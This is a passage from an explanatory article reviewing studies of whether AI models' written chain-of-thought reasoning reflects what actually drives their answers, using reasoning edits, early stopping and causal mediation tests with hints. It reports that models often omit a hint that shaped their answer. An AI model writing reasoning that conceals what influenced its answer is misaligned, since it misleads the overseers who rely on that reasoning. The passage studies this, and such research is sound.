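A reliable model would notice the false statement, correct it in writing and then answer from the corrected reasoning. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came closer to this than the open models, since they lost less accuracy and their answers matched their reasoning more often. But the researchers couldn't write the start of these models' reasoning, so they told the models in the prompt to begin with the false statement. A model may find an instruction easier to question than text that appears to be its own, so the comparison is not exact.

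Zhao and colleagues also replaced the open models' reasoning with a short sentence announcing that the final answer would follow. Accuracy changed by less than 2.3 percentage points in 23 of 25 comparisons and rose by more than 5 points in the other two. The models became less certain of their answers, but they rarely needed written reasoning to answer these questions about objects and positions correctly.

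### Stopping the reasoning early

Like Tian and colleagues, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues interrupted models' reasoning to ask for an answer. They did this after every step with 18 VLMs and recorded the probability of each option. The probabilities soon differed between responses that ended right and those that ended wrong. In the responses that ended wrong, the model's confidence in its mistake usually did not fall as it continued.

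The researchers also recorded when each model settled on its final answer, meaning the earliest step after which the answer never changed. In a test with no limit on reasoning length, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct settled on its right answers after an average of 1.3 steps, and on at least half of them at step 0, before any reasoning. The Thinking version of the same model, which was trained in long reasoning, took an average of 4.8 steps to settle on its right answers and 2.9 steps to settle on its wrong ones.

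By this definition, an answer can't change after the model has settled on it, so the evidence is how early the model settles. Settling early doesn't prove that the reasoning was irrelevant, though. The first step may contain the important observation, or the model may have worked out the answer internally and then used the written steps to check it.

Reasoning also changed many answers on maths problems. The table compares Qwen3-VL-8B's answers before and after reasoning on 436 MathVerse problems with full text descriptions.

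| Version | Right both times | Right, then wrong | Wrong, then right | Wrong both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct | 242 | 30 | 96 | 68 |
| Thinking | 122 | 5 | 185 | 124 |

After reasoning, the Thinking version corrected about 60% of the answers it initially got wrong and changed only five right answers to wrong ones. For this model and task, describing the reasoning as a justification for an answer already chosen would be misleading. But the model's accuracy without reasoning was 29%, close to the 25% expected from guessing and far below the Instruct version's 62%. Because it was trained to reason first, it may have done unusually badly when asked to answer immediately. Some of the 185 corrections may therefore have occurred because the model was back in the format it was trained to use.

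On ScienceQA's school science questions, most models were already accurate after little reasoning, and further steps barely improved their accuracy. Whether written reasoning influences an answer therefore depends on the question as well as the model.

### Objections to these tests

Balasubramanian and colleagues chose cue experiments partly because they distrust experiments that edit the reasoning. The model would probably not have written the edited text itself, so its response to that text may reveal little about how it behaves in normal use. Yamaguchi's irrelevant rationales have this problem. It is sensible for a model to ignore a rationale about a beach when the photograph shows a kitchen, but the model might still use a rationale that fits the image. Small, plausible edits, such as changing 20 to 22 in the bar-chart reasoning, avoid some of this problem.

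Their other objection is that a hidden factor may shape both the reasoning and the answer. An asterisk beside (C) 10 could lead a model to misread bar B as 22 and also make it favour (C) directly. The reasoning would then match the answer and change with it, even if the reasoning had no effect on the answer. If someone corrected the misreading and the model still chose (C), that would not prove the misreading had no influence, since the asterisk alone could be enough to keep the model on (C).

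Zaman and Srivastava's *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) used causal mediation analysis to separate these two routes in text-only models. It took questions with and without a hint, paired each version with reasoning the model had written when it saw the hint and when it didn't, and measured the probability of the hinted answer. An invented example with the asterisk shows how this works.

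| Question | Reasoning | Probability of (C) |
|---|---|---|
| No asterisk | Written without the asterisk | 0.05 |
| Asterisk | Written without the asterisk | 0.35 |
| No asterisk | Written with the asterisk present | 0.45 |

The direct effect of the asterisk is 0.35 − 0.05 = 0.30. Its effect through the reasoning is 0.45 − 0.05 = 0.40. In the last row, the question has no asterisk, so the asterisk could have influenced the answer only through the reasoning.

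Zaman and Srivastava used reasoning that never mentioned the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, its effect through the reasoning was greater than zero for all three of the smaller models they tested, on all three datasets. Reasoning can therefore omit a hint and still help produce the answer. They argue that such reasoning may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, because a short text can't list everything that affected a large network. This method also places reasoning after a question it was not written for, so the objection about unnatural input still applies.

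The researchers also sampled each response many times. With the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 responses mentioned it was close to 90% for Gemma-3-4B but below 50% for the other two small models. Taking more samples barely raised this chance when the hint was hidden metadata or black squares beside the options. A model that mentioned the hint in only 13% of responses would have about an 89% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16, but someone who read a single response would usually not learn about the hint. The model used to detect mentions was inaccurate, with a precision of 36% and a recall of 31%, although the main results held when the researchers kept only reasoning that contained none of the hint's words.

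Whether the omission is unfaithful depends on what the reader needs. If the asterisk caused the model to misread bar B, the sentence "bar B is 22" may accurately report the step that led to (C). A teacher could find the mathematical mistake in that sentence, but an examiner couldn't use it to determine whether the model copied a marked answer.

A model may also leave out influences other than the cue. It may not mention that it remembered the question from its training data or eliminated options by their wording. It may also not mention that it could have answered without the right image, like the medical models that kept their answers after an image swap. Researchers can test only for influences they think to vary, so a response that mentions the asterisk may still leave out something else that affected its answer.
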